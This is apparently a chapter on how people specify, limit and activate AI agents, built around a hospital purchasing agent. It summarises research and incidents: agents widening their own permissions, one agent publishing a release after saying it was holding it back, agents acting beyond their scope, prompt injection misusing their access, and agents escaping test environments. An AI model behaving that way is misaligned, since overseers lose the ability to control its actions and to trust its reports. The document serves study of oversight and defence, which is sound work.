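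When an agent meets a consideration that its specification doesn't list, whatever it does is a decision, whether it buys the catheters or lets the offer lapse. It will therefore decide some matters on which its principal gave no direction.

This conclusion applies equally to human employees, and it doesn't imply that the agent decides badly or that the matters are important. The head of purchasing also seems able to avoid it by adding the trigger "if anything comes up that these instructions don't cover, ask me", which gives a direction for every possible case. Strictly speaking, this defeats the argument, but only if the agent notices that it has met something the instructions don't cover. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on what agents do in such cases.

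### Defaults from roles and lessons from inspection

Baum and colleagues reply that principals never start from nothing, because someone who holds a role has duties before writing any of them down. The group leader's university has a confidentiality policy, and a supervisor owes students time. An agent that knows it is buying for a hospital could likewise take much of its agenda from procurement law and the hospital's code of conduct. Baum and colleagues concede that roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. The catheters are a hard case because the head of purchasing works both for one hospital and within a health system.

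*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) bears on how well such defaults work. It put 12 openly available models to work in simulated organisations, on tasks that an agent could complete fully only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule in the instruction, the agents broke it in 4.7% of runs. When the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to, they broke it in 32.2%. Six of the models broke the documented rules in about 6% of runs or fewer, and the other six in at least half. An institution's written rules therefore serve as defaults for only some models, and with the others the principal should repeat every important rule in the instruction. Models would probably give even less weight to an unwritten duty, such as consideration for a neighbouring clinic.

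Another reply is that inspection will improve the next version. People do specify better once they have seen a result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research agent", which searches the literature and writes long answers. They selected conversations in which the researchers had reworded their question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information the first one lacked, most often a limit on scope such as a period or place.

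A researcher who learns in this way loses some time on an answer that misses the point. The group leader's students lose a week of supervision before she notices the pattern, and the clinic across town loses its catheters. Inspection can close gaps in the specification for later runs, but it comes too late to change the decisions that revealed those gaps.

### Guessing what the principal wanted

The agent could also infer what its principal would have wanted, which sometimes works. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks to create 285 underspecified versions, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one group of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with full instructions and 47% with information missing. But it still solved 92% when the missing information was background, such as domain knowledge or who "the team" was.

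Agents are much worse at inferring restrictions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it sees) on seven versions of each of 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. When the restrictions were left unstated, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to the restrictions in only 4.7%. A principal who checked only whether the agent had finished would have seen almost no difference. A person might also have missed some of the unstated restrictions.

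Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents that maintain and operate software systems. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, 2,208 in all. The versions varied in how clearly they expressed the intended action, how precisely they identified its object and how much damage a mistake could cause. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the model and harness, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary. When agents acted on an instruction that named the object exactly, they did so correctly and stayed within the intended scope in 67.9% of runs, compared with 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects.

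Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A cautious employee would probably have hesitated more when a shared system was at risk.

An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. When Wen and colleagues gave three research agents deliberately vague questions, the agents mostly answered without noticing the missing information. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and proceeded. In three of four conditions, quality fell further in runs where the agents noticed a gap than in runs where they didn't, perhaps because agents notice only the worst gaps. A stated assumption may still help the person who inspects the work, since it shows what the agenda left unspecified.

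### When agents ask

An agent can recover much of the missing information by asking for it. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 47% to 78% once it could question a simulated user. Models asked questions in anywhere from none to 97% of trials, depending on the model and the group of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when its instructions described a user waiting in the session to answer, but 124 when they described a busy executive. The head of purchasing should therefore tell his agent if he wants it to ask him questions.

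Trinh and colleagues used tasks that were harder in this respect, because an agent had to resolve every hidden problem to succeed, and each task had nearly four on average. Models passed 67% to 91% of tasks when given all the information, depending on the model and the type of task, but 1% to 39% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask.

It also matters when an agent receives missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied it at fixed points in 84 underspecified tasks, over more than 6,000 runs. The effect was clearest in a group of tasks that took 6 to 20 actions. The success rate was 0.40 without the missing goal and 0.80 with full instructions. When the agent received the goal a tenth of the way through, the rate was 0.78. At 30% of the way it was 0.50, and by 70% the benefit had gone. Information about inputs, such as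 which file to use, remained useful until about halfway.

On their own, the models did not follow this timetable. In 100 sessions each on workplace tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. These percentages may not carry over to a 30-day run. But an agent that has done more work toward a mistaken goal has more to undo, and some of it can't be undone. For example, a hospital can't return catheters that its wards have already opened.

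Agents also tend to ask about some gaps and not others. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the object of the instruction became less clear, but not as the possible damage grew. Their plausible explanation is that an agent that sees four old files can ask which one the user means, whereas danger alone doesn't suggest a question. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to whatever the agents asked would have raised compliance with the unstated restrictions only from 4.7% to 9.4%. The instruction to ask about anything the specification doesn't cover is thus least dependable where the principal has forgotten a restriction, because the agent can finish the job without noticing that one is missing.

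Developers can improve this. Newer models than those in the experiments are already in use, and training agents to ask has had good results. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of the underspecified instructions in one test. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a trained model that matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. The harness also matters, since Ji and colleagues found that the same model asked in 31.8% of runs under one harness and 10.5% under another. The hospital's choice of product, made before the head of purchasing has written anything, therefore influences how often its agent will ask.

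He can then state the restrictions first, as Huang and colleagues recommend, because agents seldom ask about them. He can also name a colleague who will answer when he is away and has time to consider each question properly. Neither step guarantees that the agent will follow the specification, but he can enforce some restrictions without relying on the agent. For example, the bank can reject any payment above €20,000 whether or not the agent has understood the limit.

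## Bounded permissions: limiting what the system can do

A commander can rely on some of her munition's limits without knowing anything about its software. The munition can't stay in the air longer than its fuel lasts, and it can't hit a second radar because it destroys itself when it hits the first. People want to be able to rely on an AI agent's limits, such as the bank's €20,000 limit on payments, without having to understand the agent's software.

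### From weapon limits to permissions

Software has an inexact counterpart for each limit on weapons in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group.

The nearest counterpart of a target type is a list of permitted actions and counterparties. The purchasing agent may, for example, ask for quotes and place orders, but only with firms on the hospital's approved list. The only thing a munition can do to a radar is attack it, so the target type determines most of what matters about a strike. Permission to email approved suppliers is much less restrictive, because the agent could use it to ask for a price or to reveal that the hospital has four days of catheters left.

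For an AI agent, the equivalent of a weapon's area of operation is the set of systems and data it can reach. An explosion inside an area of 20 square kilometres does little damage 50 kilometres away, but information easily crosses the boundaries of a computer network. An agent confined to a single mailbox can still write to anyone with an email address, and a password in an old message may let it into another system.

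The hospital can limit how long the agent is able to act by giving it credentials that expire. A credential is a digital key, such as a password, that shows a service what its holder may do. After its two hours are up, the munition can do no more harm, except perhaps when it comes down. The agent's credentials can expire at midnight on day 30, but the orders it placed on day 29 still bind the hospital, and suppliers still know whatever it told them.

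A weapon's limit on the number of engagements corresponds to caps on an agent's actions and spending. The hospital needs both caps, since one order can cover gloves for a day or for a year. It also has to decide what counts as one action. An agent can run a short program that sends 500 emails, so the hospital has to count emails where they leave its system instead of counting program runs.

For agents, the ban on a weapon changing its own mission parameters would mean that an agent cannot edit the settings that limit what it may do. Somebody has to identify those settings, because agents have good reasons to change others, such as their work schedule. Some limits don't look like settings. For example, if the hospital lets the agent update the spreadsheet of approved suppliers, the agent can change whom it may buy from by adding a row.

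### Telling and enforcing

The hospital can write any of these limits into the agent's instructions or have software outside the agent enforce them. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) compares the two methods for settings that an agent should not change. It starts from an incident in which a user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where the agent had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its own list of writable places and created the file.

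In the experiment, the model GPT-5.6 Luna received requests that it could satisfy by loosening one of its limits. Half of the requests named the setting, and the other half described only the result the user wanted. Without any protection, the model loosened a limit in 25 of 72 cases. For example, when a user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, it opened itself to the local network in five of six attempts. Loosening the limit was the shortest way to do what the user had asked, not an act of rebellion.

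Hossain and Mahmud then added prohibitions to the instructions. A prohibition that listed the protected settings by name stopped the model in all 36 cases where the request used those names. When the request only described a result, the model still loosened a limit in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 8 without any prohibition. When the prohibition instead described the forbidden effects, the model loosened no limits if the request described a result, but it loosened one in 19 of 36 cases if the request named the setting.

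A check run when settings were saved stopped every attempt to loosen a limit. GPT-5.6 Luna and a much smaller model made such attempts in 65 of 167 cases, while permitted changes went through about as often as before. The study used only six wordings of each type of request, so the exact rates mean little. The check also covered only one tool. An agent that could run commands on the computer could have rewritten the settings file directly, so an enforced limit works only if it covers every route to the forbidden result.

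The 65 attempts also matter to anyone who inspects an agent's work. If the bank has rejected no payments after two weeks, the agent may never have tried to exceed the limit, or the limit may not be working. A log of attempts and a deliberate test of the limit before the run would help the head of purchasing tell which.

On long runs, an agent can also lose its instructions, because the harness periodically summarises earlier work to save space and the summary can omit a prohibition. *The Missing Boundary* describes two models that received the same defective summary of a content moderation task. Both drafted a recommendation to suspend five accounts. One then asked the responsible person for approval, and the other suspended the accounts immediately. In another case, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on its next turn. The bank's limit is not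 part of the agent's notes, so a bad summary can't remove it.

Outsiders can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that were left to decide how to use their access. Hidden instructions led them to misuse it in 90.55% of cases under one way of organising the agent's work and 79.05% under another. The more capable models tended to be easier to mislead because they were better at following complex instructions. Newer models may resist better, but an agent that negotiates with strangers by email should not be the only safeguard on its own access.

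The head of purchasing still needs some instructions that nobody can enforce. No bank can check whether the agent tells suppliers the truth.

### How the mechanisms work

Security engineers usually start from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Lending an agent an employee's login violates this principle. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that the agent then gets the employee's access without the employee's habits. A buyer opens one record to answer one question, but an agent can read every record the login allows. In their system, the data's owner sets the maximum access, and the people who configure a particular agent can only narrow it.

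At the hospital, the agent would get its own account, which can read stock levels and price lists but not patient files. Without access to ward records, however, it might miss the note about latex allergies and keep ordering the wrong gloves. Narrower access limits the damage an agent can do, but it also reduces the range of reasons the agent can respond to, and the tracking condition requires it to respond to reasons.

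A sandbox is a computing environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. The purchasing agent can compare prices and draft contracts there. But an order has to reach the supplier, so the sandbox needs openings, each with a check.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, describe such a check in detail. For a payment, it works as follows:

1. The agent proposes the payment and states a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
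2. A rule-based program compares the proposal with a policy that people wrote in advance. It checks, among other things, whether the policy allows this purpose, whether the agent has completed the required earlier steps, and whether the payee comes from a trusted source.
3. If every check succeeds, the program issues a signed digital permit for that action. In the banking example, the permit lasts 30 seconds and works once.
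4. A gateway in front of the bank verifies the permit and forwards the payment.

The payee check addresses the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its valid credentials. If a message gives a new bank account number for a supplier, and that number appears nowhere else, the check blocks the payment. It would also block the payment if the supplier really had changed banks, until someone at the hospital updated the record.

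Refusals can also reduce an agent's permissions. Under the default settings, an agent loses the right to change anything after two suspicious events in a row and loses all access after three. Each check takes less than 0.2 milliseconds, so most of the work is in writing the policy.

A spending cap only works if something outside the agent tracks the spending. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody noticed until a bill for $47,000 arrived, because the system had no budget, no stopping condition and no live record of costs. Ye and Tan propose that people set the budget, duration, permitted tools, success criteria and termination conditions before a run, and that the run end when any budget is exhausted. According to the paper, eight common tools for building agents could all limit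 running time and the number of steps, but none offered a cost budget.

The counter works better for payments than for computing costs. A bank knows the amount of a payment before making it and can refuse, but an agent's computing costs are known only after each step, so the last step can carry the total past the cap.

The hospital can also withhold write access, the right to change things. The agent might read the list of approved suppliers but not edit it, or prepare a contract that only a human can sign. Tomašev and colleagues recommend fine-grained permissions like these, such as permission to read only particular rows of a database. They also suggest that routine, reversible tasks can run on standing permissions, while access for high-stakes tasks should be granted only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts. The purchasing agent could then have standing permission to read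 prices but get access to payments only when it needs to pay a supplier.

### When one agent delegates to another

The purchasing agent may give part of its work to other agents, such as one that only looks up prices. If that agent receives the purchasing agent's credentials, it can also place orders. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want permissions to shrink with each handover, so that a helper receives only those its subtask needs. They also treat the right to grant permissions as a separate permission, because an agent may be good at buying gloves but bad at judging which other agents to trust. In that case, a third party should approve the handover.

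Suresh and Gao turn the shrinking into a formal rule. A permit covers an action a on a resource r, with b uses, an expiry time e and at most d further handovers. The helper's permit, marked with a dash, is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Because d must fall each time a permit is delegated, one that starts with d = 3 can be delegated at most three times. The helper can't extend the deadline or turn permission to read a price list into permission to edit it. In controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated permissions or reuse them in an unrelated session.

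However, the condition b′ ≤ b alone limits each helper's budget but not their total. An agent permitted to place five orders could satisfy it and still permit four helpers to place five orders each, for a total of 20. Ye and Tan prevent this with a conservation rule, under which the combined budgets of all subtasks may not exceed the budget of the original task. They report no violations of the rule in their experiments. A hospital that lets its agent recruit helpers needs this limit on the total.

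Enforcement also matters because agents use the access they have. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies groups of agents that go beyond their delegated task when their access allows it, without being given a harmful instruction. Enforced limits contained the resulting harm in a setting where agents built and released software. In a setting modelled on a security team, agents also caused harm while staying within their limits.

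In a long chain of delegation, the person at the start can't realistically check every helper. Tomašev and colleagues propose fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Since software can't pay damages, accepting liability only makes sense if a company is liable on the agent's behalf.

### What the caps are worth

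A limit of €20,000 per payment says nothing about the total. To see how several limits combine, suppose the hospital also gives the agent a dollar account for small orders from American suppliers. The bank allows up to $2,000 an order and five orders a day. Over 30 days, the agent could then spend

$2,000 × 5 × 30 = $300,000.

Each limit looks strict by itself, but the head of purchasing might well have hesitated to approve $300,000. If he asks the bank to cap the account at $50,000 for the whole run, the hospital can lose no more than that from the account, whether the agent makes a mistake, falls for a fraud or pursues some aim of its own. He can ask for the cap without knowing which of these is likely.

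The cap limits losses from bad purchases, but it can also be too low to cover necessary ones. If the agent spent $10,000 a day, it would reach the cap in five days. To last the month, it would have to average about $1,667 a day. If the hospital needs to spend more than that, the agent will run out of money and the wards may run out of infusion sets.

If a member of staff reviews each day's orders and can stop the run, at most $10,000 can be lost before a human looks at the orders. This assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad order and that somebody does the review every day. If nobody works at weekends, the orders from Saturday to Monday can add up to $30,000 before Monday evening's check. With weekly checks, the orders could add up to $70,000, so the total cap of $50,000 would take effect first. In general, the undetected loss can't exceed the total cap or the order limit multiplied by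 the orders per day and the days between checks, whichever is smaller.

All these figures refer to payments. If the agent can sign contracts, it could pay a supplier $1,500 and commit the hospital to two years of deliveries. A bank can't see that commitment, so the hospital would have to enforce a limit on contracts in its purchasing system. The cap and the daily check also cover only the hospital's money, so they leave out harm to others, such as the clinic across town that lost its catheters.

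### Harm within the limits

Some harms involve no spending. If the agent tells a supplier that the hospital is about to run out of catheters, the supplier can raise the price. The agent has sent one permitted message to one permitted firm, and the bank has no payment to reject. Anyone checking the next morning would discover the disclosure but could not undo it.

If the hospital withheld the stock figures, the agent wouldn't know when to order. It might be better to have one program read the figures and tell the negotiating agent only how much to buy. The negotiating agent could still hint at a shortage by placing a rush order for 3,000 catheters, but it couldn't reveal the exact figures because it wouldn't have them.

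Other harms come from combinations of permitted actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) separates violations that are visible in a single proposed action, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, from cumulative ones that are visible only alongside earlier events. Splitting a purchase is a familiar cumulative violation. Public buyers often have to invite competing bids above a certain value, and may not split a purchase to stay below it. Suppose the threshold is $7,000 and the agent needs infusion sets worth $8,000. It places four orders of $2,000 in an afternoon, and the bank approves each one. The order limit encourages splitting, because the agent can't buy that much from the dollar account any other way.

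A program that totals orders by product would catch the split purchase if someone had thought to write it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) argues that checks at isolated points can't catch such sequences, and that rules should apply to the whole record of a task. That seems right for a rule about totals. The bank's check on single payments is still useful because it stops a large payment that a review of the whole record might catch too late.

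Even the complete record of one run may not be enough to reveal a violation. Suppose one agent buys gloves for a hospital's wards and another buys them for its operating theatres. Each agent stays below the threshold for competing bids, so each record looks correct, but the hospital as a whole exceeds the threshold. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves that, for one class of violations that exist only in the relation between runs, a monitor that checks each run separately and never flags a compliant run detects none of them.

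Suresh and Gao's policies can forbid an agent to hold certain permissions together, such as reading sensitive data and writing to outsiders. This helps when the task doesn't need both, but the purchasing agent needs both because it has to read stock levels and email suppliers. Reviewing the combinations also becomes laborious as permissions are added. Their customer service policy has eight permissions and 28 pairs to consider, and their banking policy has 11 permissions and 55 pairs. With 50 permissions there would be 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Suresh and Gao's program found that no agent could obtain the permission to delete customers, because two rules contradicted each other. Software can also list the pairs, but a person still has to decide which combinations are dangerous.

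### What permission systems prevent and what they cost

Suresh and Gao tested their system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of tasks in which outsiders try to redirect an agent through the material it reads. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent no longer completed.

| Model and test | Successful attacks without the system | Successful attacks with it | Fall in completed ordinary tasks |
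|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The system clearly prevented most of these attacks, with moderate drawbacks. The drawbacks might be greater at a hospital, though. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and of the tasks that users would request, then froze them before the tests. The head of purchasing has no list of the situations his agent will meet over 30 days, so his policy may omit something the agent legitimately needs, and the system would then block it.

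The AgentCap paper also tests Progent, a 2025 system in which the model itself generates the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.35% for AgentCap, often because Progent's policies allowed only the details that the model had anticipated. This comparison comes from AgentCap's own developers and partly measures the advantage of writing policies by hand, which takes human work.

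In some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o, the attacker only wanted the agent to write a certain text, so the agent took no action that a gateway could stop. In others, the policy had left a sensitive detail unprotected or had failed to mark a source as untrusted. Someone writing permissions can forget things, just as someone writing a specification can. Simple caps did worse in a small separate test, where a version with only an expiry time and a limit on calls let eight calls through before reaching the limit.

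*APPA* (2026) reports complete protection but a larger drop in task completion. None of 720 attacks succeeded across three models, and the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks. In matched runs with the controls left open, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded. Task completion depends heavily on what happens after the system blocks an action. On another set of tasks, the agents completed only 35.0% when the system did not offer a plan for how to continue after a block.

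A human can take over a blocked task. If the purchasing agent passes one order in five to a staff member, the hospital still saves a good deal of work. But if it passes on orders mostly during shortages, when prices, suppliers and quantities are all unusual, staff get the difficult orders at the busiest time.

### When containment fails

The calculations above assume that the limits hold. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January.

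The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Legal experts have questioned whether the act covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If leading developers can lose containment, a hospital should not rely on a sandbox alone. It can choose limits that don't all fail together. The bank's spending cap would still apply to an agent that had escaped its sandbox, because the bank enforces the cap on separate computers. But the cap would not protect another organisation whose systems the agent had entered. Whether the agent can reach outsiders at all matters far more to them than how much of its principal's money it can spend.

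### Official guidance

Limits set in advance are the starting point of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, last updated in June) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools, its freedom to plan its own work and the area it can affect. It prefers fixed, enforced rules to instructions. For example, an organisation should block a tool rather than tell the agent not to use it. Where a risk is hard to capture in a rule, as with harmful content, IMDA accepts that another AI model may be the better safeguard.

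Its advice on authority is stricter than the proposals for delegation between agents. It recommends that permissions by default be narrow, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable, and that people not give an agent more access than they have themselves. Under this default, the purchasing agent could not pass even a reduced permission to its price researcher. The hospital would have to authorize the researcher separately, which takes longer but makes clear who gave it access.

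The framework includes a case similar to the hospital's, in which Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access, which expenses it may accept and the maximum for the combined bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. It also keeps salaries and account numbers from the agent, which receives only reference numbers. The company can set the maximum at total base salaries plus a margin because it knows its wage bill in advance, whereas a hospital in a shortage can only guess what catheters will cost next week.

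Other organisations limit agents by excluding some tasks. Dayos, which automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the easiest 60% of requests alone and proposes solutions for another 30%, which an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

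These are organisations' own accounts of their practice, and they are better evidence of what people can build than of how well it works. Researchers have been more cautious, and Baum and colleagues note that a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, still listed containment with guardrails in place before deployment as a research frontier for highly autonomous systems. IMDA itself warns that some risk will always remain after an organisation has set its limits, and that the organisation must decide whether to accept it. At the hospital, someone has to make that decision before the agent starts sending emails.

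## Activation: the decision to start, and who answers for it

An agent's specification and limits matter only once somebody starts it. Activation may take one click, and the click is little evidence of how much the person decided. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a fully automatic car factory that does nothing until a worker presses a button. On a normal day the robots build the intended car, and Calderonio thinks it reasonable to hold the worker responsible for it. On another day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car to work without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they only ran a program that could adapt. But he thinks it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible for a result she could not foresee or control.

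The worker's position would be different if she had known that the robots improvise and that the parts store was half empty, and if she had been able to forbid redesigns and send the shift home.

### Four conditions for a decision

Those changes correspond to four conditions. A person makes a real decision to activate a system if she knows what it does, knows the circumstances in which it will act, has set its bounds, and is free to refuse. The first condition overlaps with tracing, which requires somebody to understand the system and their own responsibility for it.

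According to Just Security, commanders need information about how a weapon fails under particular conditions, early enough to use it in planning. They can't predict everything the system will do, so they then have to weigh what remains uncertain against the needs of the operation.

Suppose the testers have told the commander that her munition dives at one decoy in five. She has seen this morning's surveillance pictures, and she 
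has drawn the search area and chosen the two hours herself. Her superior wants the radars destroyed by nightfall but lets her choose the means, so she could send aircraft instead. Her launch meets all four conditions. If instead her staff hand her a finished plan with an area she may not change, and tell her that pilots already in the air depend on the launch, other people have made most of the decision even though she still presses the button.

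The head of purchasing has more time than the commander, and at the start he probably knows his stockrooms better than she knows the villages. But he may know less about his agent than she knows about her weapon, because a demonstration and a two-week trial may not have shown him that the agent gives in to persistent sellers. If he worked out the agent's bounds with the finance department and the bank, he has set them. If the IT department installed the product with its default permissions, he has only accepted them, perhaps without knowing what they are.

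His freedom to refuse is also doubtful. If the hospital's board has already dismissed two buyers because the agent was going to do their work, refusing to start it would leave the wards without gloves in three weeks.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026) tested how a lack of alternatives affects people's sense of responsibility. 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

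All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues think this was probably because rejecting did nothing to save the drone, making it a pseudo-choice. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were, and no real drone was at risk. But it suggests that a right to refuse is of little use when refusing can't solve the problem. The head of purchasing needs an acceptable alternative, such as a buyer who can still place orders by hand for a month. He may not need many alternatives, since having six actions instead of two made little difference in the experiment.

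### What counts as one run

The commander's launch happens at a definite moment. It is harder to say when somebody activated an agent that never stops, one that starts whenever stocks run low, one that another agent started, or one that resumed on Monday after a pause. The hospital needs to know which of these activities the head of purchasing has authorized. It could treat activity as one authorized run if it meets four criteria:

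1. A named person decided to start it, for a stated purpose.
2. The system, its specification and its bounds stay the same throughout, except that people may tighten the bounds.
3. One set of totals for money, actions and time covers everything in the run, including the work of any agents it starts.
4. It has a definite end, fixed at the start.

An agent that runs permanently fails the last criterion. If the hospital switched it on two years ago, it may be acting on the decision of someone who has since retired. To meet the criterion, the hospital would have to divide the agent's operation into periods and have a person authorize each one, which amounts to renewal.

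**An agent that starts on a trigger** can still have a person who authorized each start. Suppose it starts whenever the stock of gloves falls below three weeks' supply. The head of purchasing authorized all these starts when he approved the rule, provided that the rule expires and its limits apply to all the starts combined. If each start brings a new budget of €20,000, 40 starts allow the agent to spend €800,000, a sum he may never have considered. The trigger is also his only description of the circumstances in which the agent should start. Stock can fall below three weeks' supply through ordinary use or in the first week of an epidemic, and he might have wanted the agent to start only when use is ordinary. If any email from a supplier can start the agent, suppliers decide how often it runs, and he controls only the combined limits.

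When one agent starts another, the second belongs to the same run if it draws on the same totals and stops at the same time. The price researcher might meet both conditions. But if the purchasing agent schedules a weekly price check that continues after day 30, nobody has authorized the later checks.

The second agent's acceptance of the task does not replace a human decision. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that current models comply with any request that doesn't clearly violate a safety rule, so a slight misunderstanding can pass unchallenged down a chain of agents. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context and either question it or ask a human.

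An agent that resumes after a pause may or may not be continuing the same run. If it stops on Friday because the bank's system is down and resumes on Monday, the run is the same because nothing relevant has changed. If the manufacturer installs a new model over the weekend, the run ends under the second criterion, because the head of purchasing learned only what the old model did. This is inconvenient, but the hospital could ask the manufacturer to keep one version in place for 30 days.

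Suppose he stops the agent on day 10 because of an odd order and goes on leave, and his deputy restarts it on day 24. The restart meets all four criteria, but it should not, because he had withdrawn his authorization. The list therefore needs a fifth criterion: a run ends when a human deliberately stops it, and only someone who knows the reason for the stop may start another.

### Release gates

A person can also decide again after the agent has done the work but before the work has any effect. At a release gate, a human decides whether a result may become permanent or public. Software can have a release gate, but a munition can't because its result is an explosion. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) shows this kind of gate in a platform that supports a healthcare practice's scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Coding agents built the platform for an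 operator who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

The operator delegated the coding and much of the technical review but kept the decisions with lasting effects. She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the change. The change then went to staging, a private version of the platform where she could try it out. It entered production, the version in actual use, only after she explicitly approved it. The coding agents could not access production data. She also decided which lessons they would carry into later sessions.

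Staging worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. The clearest failures concerned things she could learn about only from other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running but reported no failure. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor that could act without her approval misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

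A release gate is therefore only as good as the evidence the decision-maker has. The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed, and she recreated faults to see whether the tests caught them. When Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four outside sources on security, the checks covered 69 of 84 items. They don't conclude that the platform was secure or that the workflow reduced defects. The case involves one operator, who helped create the system and its rules and may see both too favourably. The reviewing agents were also from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems.

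The purchasing agent could hold its orders until four o'clock, when the head of purchasing releases or rejects them. By then he knows the supplier, price and quantity, which he didn't know on the first morning. The four conditions apply again, so he must be able to recognise a bad order and reject it without leaving a ward short of supplies. But his review comes too late to control the negotiation, because suppliers have already read the agent's emails.

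### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose the activation met every condition and the agent still caused harm in a way that nobody foresaw. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" here, because no one had enough control or foresight to be responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that there is no gap. Their argument has four premises:

1. People have an obligation, because of their roles, to guard against the harm that their activities may do to others. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuries during an operation.
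2. A principal's normative agenda, her written instructions and reasons for the agent, sets out what her role requires her to protect. Directing an agent in advance is therefore also part of her role.
3. For someone who uses an agent, guarding against harm consists in writing the agenda, inspecting the agent's work and revising the agenda. Her role requires nothing more.
4. What people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. This principle comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff.

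The first three premises imply that a principal fulfills her obligation by properly directing her agent in advance. With the fourth, they also determine what to ask her after something goes wrong. If a research-group leader's agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, we should ask whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work as carefully as the risks demanded, regardless of whether she foresaw that message. Even if she did both, she owes an answer, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that kind of harm.

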